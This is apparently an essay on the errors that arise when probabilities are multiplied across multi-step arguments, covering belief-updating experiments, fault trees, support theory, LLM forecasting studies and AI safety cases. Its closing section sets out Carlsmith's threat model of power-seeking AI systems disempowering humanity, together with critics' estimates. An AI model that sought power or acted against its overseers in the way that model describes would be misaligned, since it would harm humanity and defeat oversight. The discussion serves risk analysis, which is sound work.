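*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024), a larger study in economics, provides better evidence on the direction of the error. Its online experiment had 450 participants. Each participant knew how many blue and orange balls were in each of two bags, and that a virtual coin flip had picked one of the bags. The computer drew a ball from that bag, and the participant gave the probability that the bag was bag A. One group saw the ball's colour before answering. Another group had to imagine one colour without seeing the ball, and a third gave answers for both possible colours side by side.

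People who saw the ball were off by 7.2 percentage points on average from the answer that the laws of probability give. Imagining one colour added 4 points to this error, an increase of more than half. Both groups also tended to respond too weakly to the signal. Aina and colleagues measured the strength of the response with an exponent on the odds, where 1 is correct, and estimated 0.76 for those who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined one. Taken alone, an exponent of 0.63 turns odds that should be 4 to 1 into about 2.4 to 1, so that a person says 71% instead of 80%. With an exponent of 0.76, the person says 74%.

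People who saw the ball therefore also updated too little, and imagining the evidence made this error worse. The extra error was larger for stronger signals, which fits Yudkowsky's idea that the biggest surprises are the hardest to imagine properly. Practice did not help, as the error of those who imagined one colour grew slightly over the ten rounds.

The result seems to have surprised specialists. Before collecting the data, the researchers asked economists whether people who judged both possible colours in advance would be less accurate than people who had seen the ball. Only one of the 38 who answered expected this. In the experiment, those who judged both colours had an error 2.4 points higher than those who had seen the ball.

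This third group also points to a possible remedy, which is to compare the two colours side by side. Doing so removed the harm done by imagining when the colours were equally informative, but did not help when one was much more informative than the other. A capability argument looks more like the second case. In the example with four subclaims, a true subclaim is about two and a half times as probable under sound testing as under unsound testing, while a false one is 30 times as probable under unsound testing as under sound testing. An assessor who considers both possibilities may therefore still misjudge how strong the evidence from a true subclaim is.

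Economists call this difficulty a failure of contingent thinking, and Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review experiments in which it keeps people from maximising their profits. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) offers a theory of how the failure produces wrong probabilities, in which people work out the implications of a given fact more fully than those of a hypothesis. In the extreme case where they work out none of a hypothesis's implications, their conditional beliefs show correlation neglect, meaning that they treat related pieces of evidence as unrelated. The theory would fit the capability example, where the first subclaim bears on the second only through the quality of the testing, which the assessor does not know. If the assessor does not reason from the first subclaim through testing quality to the second, the second keeps its marginal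 probability.

Assessors are also likely to update too little because it is hard to give up a rule of thumb over an imagined result. An assessor judges many steps with the same few rules, such as "developers usually overlook something". If three subclaims that the assessor doubted all turned out true, this would be evidence against the rule and a reason to trust whoever had predicted all three. But imagining the result does not supply that person's reasons, so the assessor would have to defer to a view without understanding it.

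The argument is plausible but harder to test than the effect of a single imagined ball. The reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on AI takeover tended to rate either every step high or every step low, but this pattern does not confirm the argument, because each reviewer might have conditioned correctly on their own beliefs. The argument also matters less when the earlier steps are expected to succeed. A sceptic who gives each subclaim 0.3 would have to revise their beliefs a lot if three came true, while an assessor who gives each 0.92 would have to revise them only a little.

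The experiments support the tendency Yudkowsky describes, but its size is somewhat uncertain. The participants were students and online volunteers who supposed one thing at a time. The last step of a ten-step argument requires supposing nine things at once, which could make the problem worse. However, professionals who know the tests might do better than participants guessing about swing states.

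### Right conditionals that look too high

People are still reluctant to write numbers near 1 when they estimate conditional probabilities, and conditioning can make that reluctance matter more. In the four-subclaim example, the marginal probabilities are all 0.922, so an assessor who never goes above 0.95 can report them unchanged. The correct conditional probabilities are higher, and the last three are above 0.95. An assessor who conditions perfectly but then cuts those three to 0.95 gets 0.79 instead of 0.83. With eight subclaims, all the correct conditionals exceed 0.95, and cutting them to 0.95 gives a product of 0.66. Multiplying the eight marginal probabilities, each also cut to 0.95, gives the same result with less effort.

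### Steps that can be skipped

When a conclusion can be true without one of the steps, as in the earlier example with subclaims A and B, the product is only a lower bound. The law of total probability supplies what is missing. For a conclusion C and a step S,

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S)

A chain keeps the first half of the sum and drops the second.

Arbital points out that Trump never needed Silver's sixth stage, the convention fight, because he won enough delegates in the fifth. Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 0.6 chance of collecting enough delegates, and then a 0.98 chance of the nomination. Without enough delegates, the candidate has a 0.4 chance of winning a contested convention. The total is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.75. An estimator who treats the contested convention as a stage that every nominee must pass multiplies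 0.6 by 0.4 and gets 0.24. (Silver may have meant his 50% for the last stage to cover both possibilities, in which case his mistake lay elsewhere.)

Philosophers of religion had disputed the same point earlier. Alvin Plantinga argued that historical evidence alone cannot make the central claims of Christianity very probable. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he introduces the method with an example about guests at a party. The probability that Paul is there is 0.9. If Paul is there, the probability that Eleonore is there is also 0.9. If Eleonore is there, the probability for Vonnie is 0.8, and if Vonnie is there, the probability for Jim is 0.95. Plantinga multiplies these four numbers and concludes that the probability that Jim is there is at least 0.616.

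The words "at least" matter because 0.616 is only a lower bound on the probability that Jim comes. Plantinga explains in a footnote that Eleonore might come without Paul, and gives the formula for total probability. Suppose that each guest's decision depends only on whether the previous guest comes, and that each has an even chance of coming if the previous one stays away. Then the probability is 0.86 for Eleonore, 0.76 for Vonnie and 0.84 for Jim. Jim is more likely to come than Vonnie, although he is later in the chain, and his probability is well above 0.616.

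Plantinga then applies the method to a chain from the existence of God, through a revelation and the teachings of Jesus, to the resurrection and beyond. He gives the steps probabilities that he considers generous, mostly around 0.8 or 0.9. Swinburne reports the product as 0.35 and objects that Plantinga mentions but then ignores other routes to the conclusion, which could be true even if some of the intermediate propositions were false.

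Swinburne admits that this does not apply to every step. The resurrection, for example, is one of the claims at issue, so the conclusion requires it. The same test is useful for a safety case. "The model gives no serious help with novel attacks" is part of the developer's claim, so the claim is false if that statement is false. "The model scored no higher than an apprentice on these tasks" is only a reason for believing the claim. Suppose the statement about scores has a probability of 0.8, and the claim has a probability of 0.95 if that statement is true and 0.6 if it is false. The chain gives 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The full sum adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the case where the statement is false, giving 0.88.

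But the 0.6 needs its own support. An assessor who cannot explain why the model would be safe despite a high score should probably report only "at least 0.76". A lower bound is cautious when the conclusion is that a system is safe, but when the conclusion is that a disaster will happen, anyone who reads the lower bound as an estimate will underestimate the danger.

The religious dispute also concerns evidence that arrives later. McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, argues that Plantinga confused a prior probability, judged before the specific evidence, with a posterior probability, judged after it. Plantinga treated the probability of God's existence on general background knowledge as an upper limit on the probability of everything later in the chain. McGrew replies that strong testimony about the resurrection raises the probability of both God's existence and the later claims.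 She compares this to getting an e-mail from a Croatian when one has never heard of Croatia. The e-mail can make it very probable that the sender exists, even if the existence of any Croatians seemed improbable beforehand.

In the capability example too, confidence in the four subclaims together can rise above the 0.9 that the assessor first assigned to sound testing. Suppose an outside team establishes that the first two subclaims are true. The probability of sound testing is now 0.98, and the probability that all four subclaims hold is 0.95. Anyone who updates the later steps of a safety case with new evidence has to update the earlier ones too, or the product will mix old probabilities with new ones.

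This does not make McGrew's or Swinburne's conclusions about Christianity correct, since those depend on the strength of the historical evidence. Swinburne also concedes that, on fixed evidence, adding a statement to a conclusion can never make the whole more probable. He objects that the size of the drop depends on details that Plantinga's general argument does not settle.

### Adding up the alternatives

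People who take skipped steps seriously can make the reverse error. They list many ways something could happen, give each a modest probability and add the probabilities. Adding is right only if no two ways can happen together. Otherwise the sum counts the overlap more than once.

In the capability example, each of the four kinds of attack is a possible route to harm, and the subclaim about each has a 0.078 probability of being false. Adding these probabilities gives 0.31 for the probability that at least one subclaim is false, and treating the subclaims as independent gives 0.28. The correct probability is 0.17, because the subclaims tend to fail together when the testing was bad.

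Reluctance to write very small numbers inflates the sum further. Someone who gives every route to disaster at least 2% will reach 100% by the fiftieth route. Treating the routes as independent still gives a total of at least 64%. A motivated pessimist can therefore raise the estimated risk by listing more routes, just as a motivated sceptic can lower it by listing more stages.

For a safety claim, the two errors are the same error. "None of these attacks will work" means that the first attack will not work, the second will not work, and so on. Assigning each attack at least a 2% chance of working therefore means assigning each subclaim at most a 98% chance of being true.

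The correction for overlap also relies on conditioning. Each new route should add only the probability that it works and all the earlier ones do not. In the example these additions are 0.078, 0.042, 0.027 and 0.021, which total about 0.17. To find them, an assessor has to suppose that the earlier routes fail and then judge the next one. If assessors adjust too little for that supposition, as people did with the imagined balls, they will leave each later route's probability too close to its original 0.078 and overestimate the total risk.

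## What splitting reveals that a single judgement misses

Listing fifty routes to harm and giving each a small probability can leave an assessor with far too much doubt, but listing none can leave too little, because people tend to overlook possibilities that a question does not mention. The main evidence for this tendency comes from experiments in which researchers changed only how much detail they used to describe a problem.

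### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, much as a safety case divides a claim into subclaims. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

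The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". A group of 93 college students saw this tree and estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. Another 29 saw a tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, and 26 saw one without those for the battery, fuel and other engine problems. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the amount the first group gave those causes. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

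| Group | Share for "all other problems" on the full tree | Share it should have had on the pruned tree | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students with the first pruned tree doubled the share for "all other problems" when they should have multiplied it by six. They gave most of the difference to the branches they could see, raising the battery's share from 26% to 43%. The mechanics did better, but they still gave "all other problems" only about half the share it should have had. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported a similar result. People who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, but they also failed to adjust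 fully for missing branches.

People's tendency to spread probability evenly over the options a question lists, described in Section 2, cannot explain this result by itself. The pruned trees had four branches, so an even split would give "all other problems" 25%. The correct share was higher, so anyone who compromised between the two would have answered above 25%, but all three groups answered below it.

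According to *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, the underestimate arose because the missing causes were harder to bring to mind, and uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made it worse. The paper also reports an experiment that varied how credible the tree's cover story was, in case people assumed that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important, and it attributes none of the underestimate to credibility.

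The most important result for safety claims comes from a second study. People who saw a pruned tree divided the probability of failure differently among the causes, and they also gave a lower total probability that the car would fail to start.

A developer who writes "the model gives no serious help with cyberattacks" as a single subclaim has in effect drawn a tree with no branches. Suppose the evidence warrants 50% doubt about the subclaim, with 10 points from attacks the assessor has in mind and 40 from attacks nobody has named. The mechanics moved only about 40% of the share they should have moved to "all other problems". An assessor who does the same with the unnamed attacks counts 16 of the 40 points and reports 26% doubt instead of 50%. For a claim that deserves only 10% doubt, with 4 points unnamed, the same assessor reports 7.6%. An unsplit judgement can therefore greatly overstate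 confidence in a doubtful claim, but only slightly overstate it in a sound one. By contrast, the ceiling on step probabilities causes the largest errors for claims that deserve high confidence.

### Why a named possibility seems more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

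P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. If somebody unpacks A, by naming the separate ways in which it could happen, the total support for the named parts is at least as large as the support for A described as a whole. Unpacking A therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking B lowers it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that "the model can help with a serious attack" has a support of 1 and "it cannot" has a support of 9, so the assessor gives the first claim a probability of 1/10, or 10%. If somebody then splits that claim into help with phishing, finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, with supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the total support is 2 and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the developer instead unpacks the reasons why the model would fail, and the support for "it cannot" grows from 9 to 14, the probability falls to 1/15,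 or about 7%. Whoever chooses which side to unpack can therefore change the probability, and the theory does not determine which answer is closest to the truth.

Tversky and Koehler also found that people are consistent about simple yes-or-no questions. Someone who gives "safe" 90% will usually give "unsafe" 10%. Asking the question both ways is therefore a poor check on a safety judgement, because a person can give matching answers while overlooking the same failures both times. With three or more possibilities, the separate probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability of the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies, such as the number of cases in 100, than when they estimate probabilities. But the students with the fault trees were estimating cases in 100 and still neglected the missing branches.

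Unpacking may also help with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. In 2004, the psychologists Kruger and Evans showed that people underestimate less if they first break the task into its parts. This evidence is valuable because the estimates can be compared with the time the task eventually takes. However, a 2021 survey experiment with online workers failed to confirm that unpacking a to-do list reduces the fallacy.

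The planning result doesn't transfer directly to safety claims. Researchers already knew that most people's time estimates were too short, so anything that lengthened them was likely to improve them. But the two sides dispute whether unsplit safety judgements are too optimistic. One reason to think they are is that people often overestimate the probability that several things will all go right, as a safety claim usually requires.

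In a poster by Carney (2023), unpacking lengthened time estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it came from chance and not from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about whether a finished model has a certain capability comes mostly from lack of knowledge, because the model either has it or does not. If Carney's result holds beyond time estimates, naming the parts might change judgements about capabilities less than judgements about accidents, but one poster is weak evidence for this.

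### When the parts add up to too much

The experiments on subadditivity do not prove that people forgot anything when they judged the whole. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) shows that random errors alone could make the parts add up to more than the whole. Suppose a person estimates a probability by recalling instances and counting how many fit, and that each instance has a small probability d of ending up on the wrong side of the count. For an event whose true probability is p, the average estimate is

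(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If we split the event into n mutually exclusive parts, the estimates of the parts add up to (1 − 2d)p + nd. The estimate of the whole event is (1 − 2d)p + d, so the sum exceeds it by (n − 1)d, which grows with every extra part. For a yes-or-no question, the two parts cover every possibility, so p is 1 and the estimates correctly add up to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1.

With d = 0.02, an assessor whose doubt about a claim should be 10% reports 11.6% on average when judging the claim as a whole. If the same assessor judges ten separate routes to failure and adds up the estimates, the total averages 29.6%, which is less accurate even though the assessor has thought of nothing new. On this account, nobody's average estimate can exceed 1 − d, or 0.98 here, which would be one source of the ceiling on step probabilities.

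Noise of this kind doesn't explain the fault-tree results. Random errors pull every estimate towards one half, so they would barely change a share that should be 47%, but the students gave 14%. An increase in doubt after splitting could come from noise or from failures that the single judgement left out, so it reveals something only if the assessor can point to such a failure.

Splitting can also raise the total probability assigned to failure when the assessor has discovered nothing new. Fox and his colleagues call this partition dependence, a pull towards dividing probability evenly among the listed possibilities. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in their car study, where people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% probability that a model is safe, and the assessor's answer gives 80% weight to the evidence and 20%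 to an even split. If the question lists only "safe" and "unsafe", the assessor gives an 86% probability that the model is safe. If it divides "unsafe" into four kinds of failure, that probability falls to 80%.

| Options in the question | Even split gives "safe" | Assessor's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" and "unsafe" | 1/2 | 0.86 |
| "Safe" and three kinds of harm | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| "Safe" and ten kinds of harm | 1/11 | 0.78 |
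| Three reasons why it is safe, and "unsafe" | 3/4 | 0.91 |

The evidence is the same in every row. A critic could use the third list and a developer could use the fourth, and both could call their work careful analysis.

Naming the parts of an event can also lower its judged probability. In six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011), greater detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to call to mind. Redden and Frederick's explanation was that longer descriptions are harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Naming untypical parts can have a similar effect. In three studies in *Unpacking estimates of task duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014), unpacking a complex task raised, lowered or did not change people's estimates of how long it would take, depending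 on how typical the named parts were and when in the task they came.

A list of exotic attacks might make an assessor less worried than the word "attack" alone would. Someone who hears "the model helps to sabotage a satellite, or helps in some other attack" may judge the likelihood of any attack by that of satellite sabotage, and forget about phishing. Splitting a claim into examples is most useful when they include ordinary failures that the assessor had not considered.

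### Operators in nuclear plants

Engineers who assess nuclear plants face the same difficulty when they estimate how often operators make mistakes. Several methods in their field, human-reliability analysis, provide a standard error probability for a task, which the analyst then adjusts for conditions such as stress or time pressure. SPAR-H, developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for making a diagnosis.

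An analyst who treats "open the valve to restore cooling" as one action starts from a failure probability of 0.001. Another might divide it into finding the valve, checking its label, turning it and confirming the flow. Four actions at 0.001 each give about 0.004, so the same operator doing the same job now seems four times as likely to fail. This happens because the standard figure stays at 0.001 however small the action, which caps the probability of success for each action at 0.999.

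The finer analysis may still be better. Writing out the steps could draw attention to two valves with nearly identical labels, which would justify a higher failure probability for that step. But an operator who turns the wrong valve may notice that the flow doesn't change and correct the mistake. Adding the steps' failure probabilities counts that as a failure of the task, although cooling was restored. Steps can also fail together, since an operator who has misunderstood the problem is likely to get several wrong.

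In principle, analysts could find out which figure is right by watching operators do the whole task in a simulator. In 1,000 attempts, they would expect one failure if the first figure is right and four if the second is, a difference barely large enough to tell the two apart.

Splitting a safety claim into many subclaims has not protected nuclear engineers from overconfidence. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a multimillion-dollar assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated the probability of a core melt. Slovic and colleagues report that a review committee was certain the study's error bands were too narrow, though it could not say by how much. The committee blamed too little data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty through the calculation.

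Slovic and colleagues also list accidents caused by connections between parts. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Several early flights of the DC-10 airliner failed because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. An assessor could give each of the five cooling systems its own branch, judge every branch carefully and still miss the risk of a fire that damages them all. Splitting helps to find failures within a branch, but someone has to look separately for failures that affect several branches.

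### Language models asked with and without subquestions

Researchers can easily compare the two ways of judging in language models, because they can put the same question to a model many times with different instructions. Models' estimates also resemble people's in some respects. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that when GPT-4 and other models of the time estimated the same probability repeatedly, their answers varied most around the middle of the scale and least near its ends, as one leading theory of human judgement predicts. If such noise is present, splitting a question could inflate a language model's doubt as it inflates a person's.

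The best recent test of splitting is in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 questions about events in late 2025. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions whose answers would help with the main question. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then used all of that material to make a single forecast for the main question, without multiplying any probabilities. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also forecast each main question without the subquestions.

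Bosse and colleagues compared the two sets of forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasts scored 0.132 with subquestions and 0.141 without. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples, so the gain is probably real but could still be luck.

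The gain came entirely from calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the model became slightly worse at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Some of the improvement may come from having more information rather than from splitting, because the subquestions brought extra research, most of it done two days later than the research for the main questions. A fairer comparison would have included an equal amount of extra research on the unsplit questions.

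An earlier experiment, in which the models got no extra research, found no benefit from splitting. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models from 2024. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a prompt to break the event down worsened the Brier score by 0.007 and a prompt to build up a rough estimate from parts worsened it by 0.008, differences small enough to be due to chance. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning, which asks the model to explicitly update probabilities on evidence, worsened the score by 0.03, which chance does not plausibly explain. It also produced the boldest forecasts, on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures may not apply to them.

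The two studies suggest that subquestions help a model when they lead it to new evidence, and help little when the model only rearranges the evidence it already has. For a safety case, this supports using the list of subclaims to decide what to test. The assessor can then judge the whole claim once, using the test results. This way, the assessor still identifies possible failures but doesn't have to multiply a long series of guessed probabilities.

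But a model may choose the wrong subquestions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name the cruxes of a forecast in advance. It defines a crux as a subquestion on which a model's separate attempts at the same forecast disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. To find the actual cruxes, the researchers had the models make each forecast many times and compared the attempts in pairs. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus.

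The cruxes that models named in advance matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle of the same list would have. For the basketball games, this happened even though the models had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. The study shows that a model's list of deciding factors is poor evidence of what makes its own answers differ. The predicted subquestions may still matter, because a subquestion that every attempt answers the same way is not a crux by this definition, however much the forecast depends on it. In a safety case, such a subquestion could be the most dangerous one, because every attempt might share the same false assumption.

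### Comparing the answers with outcomes

None of the fault-tree studies checked the students' or mechanics' answers against records of why cars failed to start. The researchers could use the full tree to check whether answers were consistent, but not whether they were accurate. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of delays, while mechanics who saw it blamed the battery for 41%. A few hundred breakdown reports from a garage would have shown which figure was closer, and whether the full tree had improved anyone's estimate.

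The same three researchers did compare confidence with the truth in another experiment, which Slovic and colleagues also describe. They asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1, or 99% confidence, were right 73% of the time. Answers given odds of a million to one or more were right 90% of the time. In a further experiment with 40 other people, a 20-minute lecture on probability helped somewhat, but answers given odds of 50 to 1 or more were still right only 83% of the time.

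These results are a warning for both sides of the dispute. They support the suspicion that a confident judgement of a whole claim may be too high. They also undermine the easy fix of raising every step to 0.99 until the product matches that judgement, because the people in this experiment were wrong about a quarter of the time when they claimed that much confidence. (The questions were hard and the participants were not specialists, so engineers judging systems they have tested may do better.)

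A direct test would have some assessors judge each of a large number of safety claims as a whole while others split the same claims, with the same evidence and the same time. Each group would record its figures before anyone knew the outcomes. If whole judgements average 0.90 and split ones 0.60, twenty claims would give strong evidence about which is more accurate, since about two should turn out false if the whole judgements are right and about eight if the split ones are. Telling 0.90 from 0.95 would take several hundred claims.

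For claims about AI models, the harder problem is finding out whether a claim was true. A later team can disprove a claim that a model lacks an ability by getting the model to show it. But a year without a known attack after release is weak evidence that the claim was true, because attackers may not have tried or may not have been noticed. The most useful claims for such a test are therefore ones that someone can check soon afterwards, such as whether a second team with more time can get the model to complete a task that the first team thought it couldn't do.

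## One argument about AI takeover estimated in few steps and in many

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, estimated the same conclusion at several levels of detail and made every step explicitly conditional on the earlier ones. Dozens of other people then put their own numbers on the same steps. A second team can check a claim about an existing model within weeks, but nobody can check a forecast for 2070 soon, so these estimates cannot show whether splitting a claim into more steps makes people more accurate. They can still show whether a person's figures move when the number of steps changes.

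### Six premises and about 5%

The systems Carlsmith worries about outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
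|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
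| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He would have added one or two percentage points for catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance because somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

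He did not trust the figure much. When he used low estimates for every premise and then high ones, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce an increase of that size. Raising every premise except premise 6 by about 15% of its value (65% to 75%, for example, or 40% to 46%) doubles the product.

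### The same argument in three steps

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and listed its main mechanisms as risks to his own estimate. To reduce them, he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and also in a positive form, where each premise describes how the world avoids disaster.

| Version | Probabilities | Implied chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises, negative | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% |
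| Three premises, negative | 65%, 35%, 20% | 4.6% |
| Three premises, positive | 35%, 65%, 80% | 4.6% |
| Six premises, positive | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | 5.1% |

In the positive versions, one true premise is enough to avoid catastrophe, so the calculation adds probabilities as well as multiplying them. With three premises, the world avoids disaster if nobody can build the systems (0.35), if people can build them but safe ones are not much harder to build (0.65 × 0.65), or if safe ones are much harder to build but no catastrophe follows (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80). The total probability of avoiding disaster is about 0.95.

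The three-step figures mostly agree with the six-step ones. Premises 2 and 3 of the long version multiply to 32%. The short version uses 35% instead because, Carlsmith explains, it no longer assumes strong incentives. The extra three points amount to a 15% chance that premise 3 holds even if premise 2 fails. The short version's final premise, at 20%, is slightly too low. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version cannot be less probable than the long one, yet it comes out at 4.6% against 5.1%. Raising the final premise to 23% would fix this.

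If the extra steps had lowered the estimate, the short version should have given a higher one. It did not, but this is weak evidence that the extra steps had no effect. Carlsmith had the six-step answer first and tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. He doubted that the exercise removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in six premises. In a better test, someone would estimate both versions without first reconciling them.

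### Two quick estimates by Nate Soares

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, came close to running that test on himself. In his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the three premises of the short version 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. He guessed that his off-the-cuff numbers for the six-premise version would give a lower probability. He then wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

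Soares knew the fallacy well and expected it, but his estimate still fell eight points when he added three steps. Half of the drop comes from the last part of the argument. In the short version, he gave the step from dangerous systems to catastrophe 95%. In the long version, he split that step into three, giving one part 100% and the other two 95% each, which multiply to about 90%. To match his earlier figure, he would have needed about 97.5% for each of those two, but he was choosing numbers to the nearest five points, so his closest options were 95% and 100%. He thought his conditional probabilities would probably drift upwards if he reflected for longer.

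Soares complains more generally that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%, and Soares worried that the estimate was mostly a product of its format.

Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 4.6% come from the same three premises, so the number of steps cannot fully explain the seventeenfold gap between them. They disagree about alignment (whether developers can make such systems pursue the goals they intend) and about how governments and companies would respond to early disasters. Soares could answer that Carlsmith's three figures were condensed from six cautious ones, and the appendix does not rule that out. But an assessor who fully accepted that criticism would still have to decide whether to give the second premise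 35% or 95%, and counting steps does not help with that decision.

### Which side gets the conjunction

Soares did not think the positive versions answered his objection. They list several ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which will do, so middling probabilities push the chance of survival up towards 7/8 with three steps and 63/64 with six. In both forms, catastrophe needs everything to happen and survival needs only one thing. He wanted the estimator to try the reverse as well, and offered an example. For humanity to survive to 2070, suppose it needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. (He stressed that these were not his own figures.)

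The example works only if survival requires all three conditions. Carlsmith replied to Soares that it pretty clearly does not, because humanity has some chance even with less time or less competent researchers. If humanity certainly survives when all three conditions hold, and has an even chance when any of them fails, its chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%, rather than 22.5%. Carlsmith's own calculation relies on a weaker assumption, that his six premises together are enough for catastrophe, so other routes to catastrophe can only raise his figure. He thought those routes accounted for less than half of the total risk, so the total could still be nearly twice his figure.

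Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, raised a related objection about framing. He argued that the premises lead a reader to ask how likely a particular AI system is to disempower humanity, when the harder question is how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer will deploy such a system. The two questions are logically linked, but the second makes it easier to see that one careless developer among many is enough. For example, if each of twenty developers independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%, but a person picturing a typical developer might give a much lower estimate. Lifland's own probabilities for the premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35 to 40%. Carlsmith accepted that his report could stress the need to reach a state in which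 no developer will deploy such a system. He thought that estimating the chance of a good outcome in general would bring in too many other risks, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

### What an unsplit claim can hide

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, objected to the 5% chance of disaster given in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. It implies 95% confidence that there will be no disaster, which seemed to him very high. The world looked to him like one heading for this kind of disaster. He thought that if a claim is true, a long and careful study of it should not end in 94% confidence that it is false, and that such a result probably comes from a mistake in method. His first guess was the multiple-stage fallacy.

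Bensinger himself raised the obvious reply that someone can study an urn holding balls of seventeen colours for months and still be right to doubt that the next ball will be magenta. Some claims are improbable because a lot must happen for them to be true, and the disagreement is over whether AI takeover is one of them.

Carlsmith replied to Bensinger that leaving a claim unsplit can hide how many conditions it depends on. "AI takeover by 2070" requires at least that people build the systems, that the systems are hard to make safe, and that attempts to stop them fail. In his exchange with Soares, he said that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation brings out without exaggerating it. His example of a claim that should be broken up was being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Where one underlying fact links several premises,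 he would make that fact a premise. For Trump's nomination in 2016, he suggested the premise "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner", with some allowance for the chance that Trump wins even if that premise is false. Putting the soundness of the testing first in a capability argument applies the same remedy.

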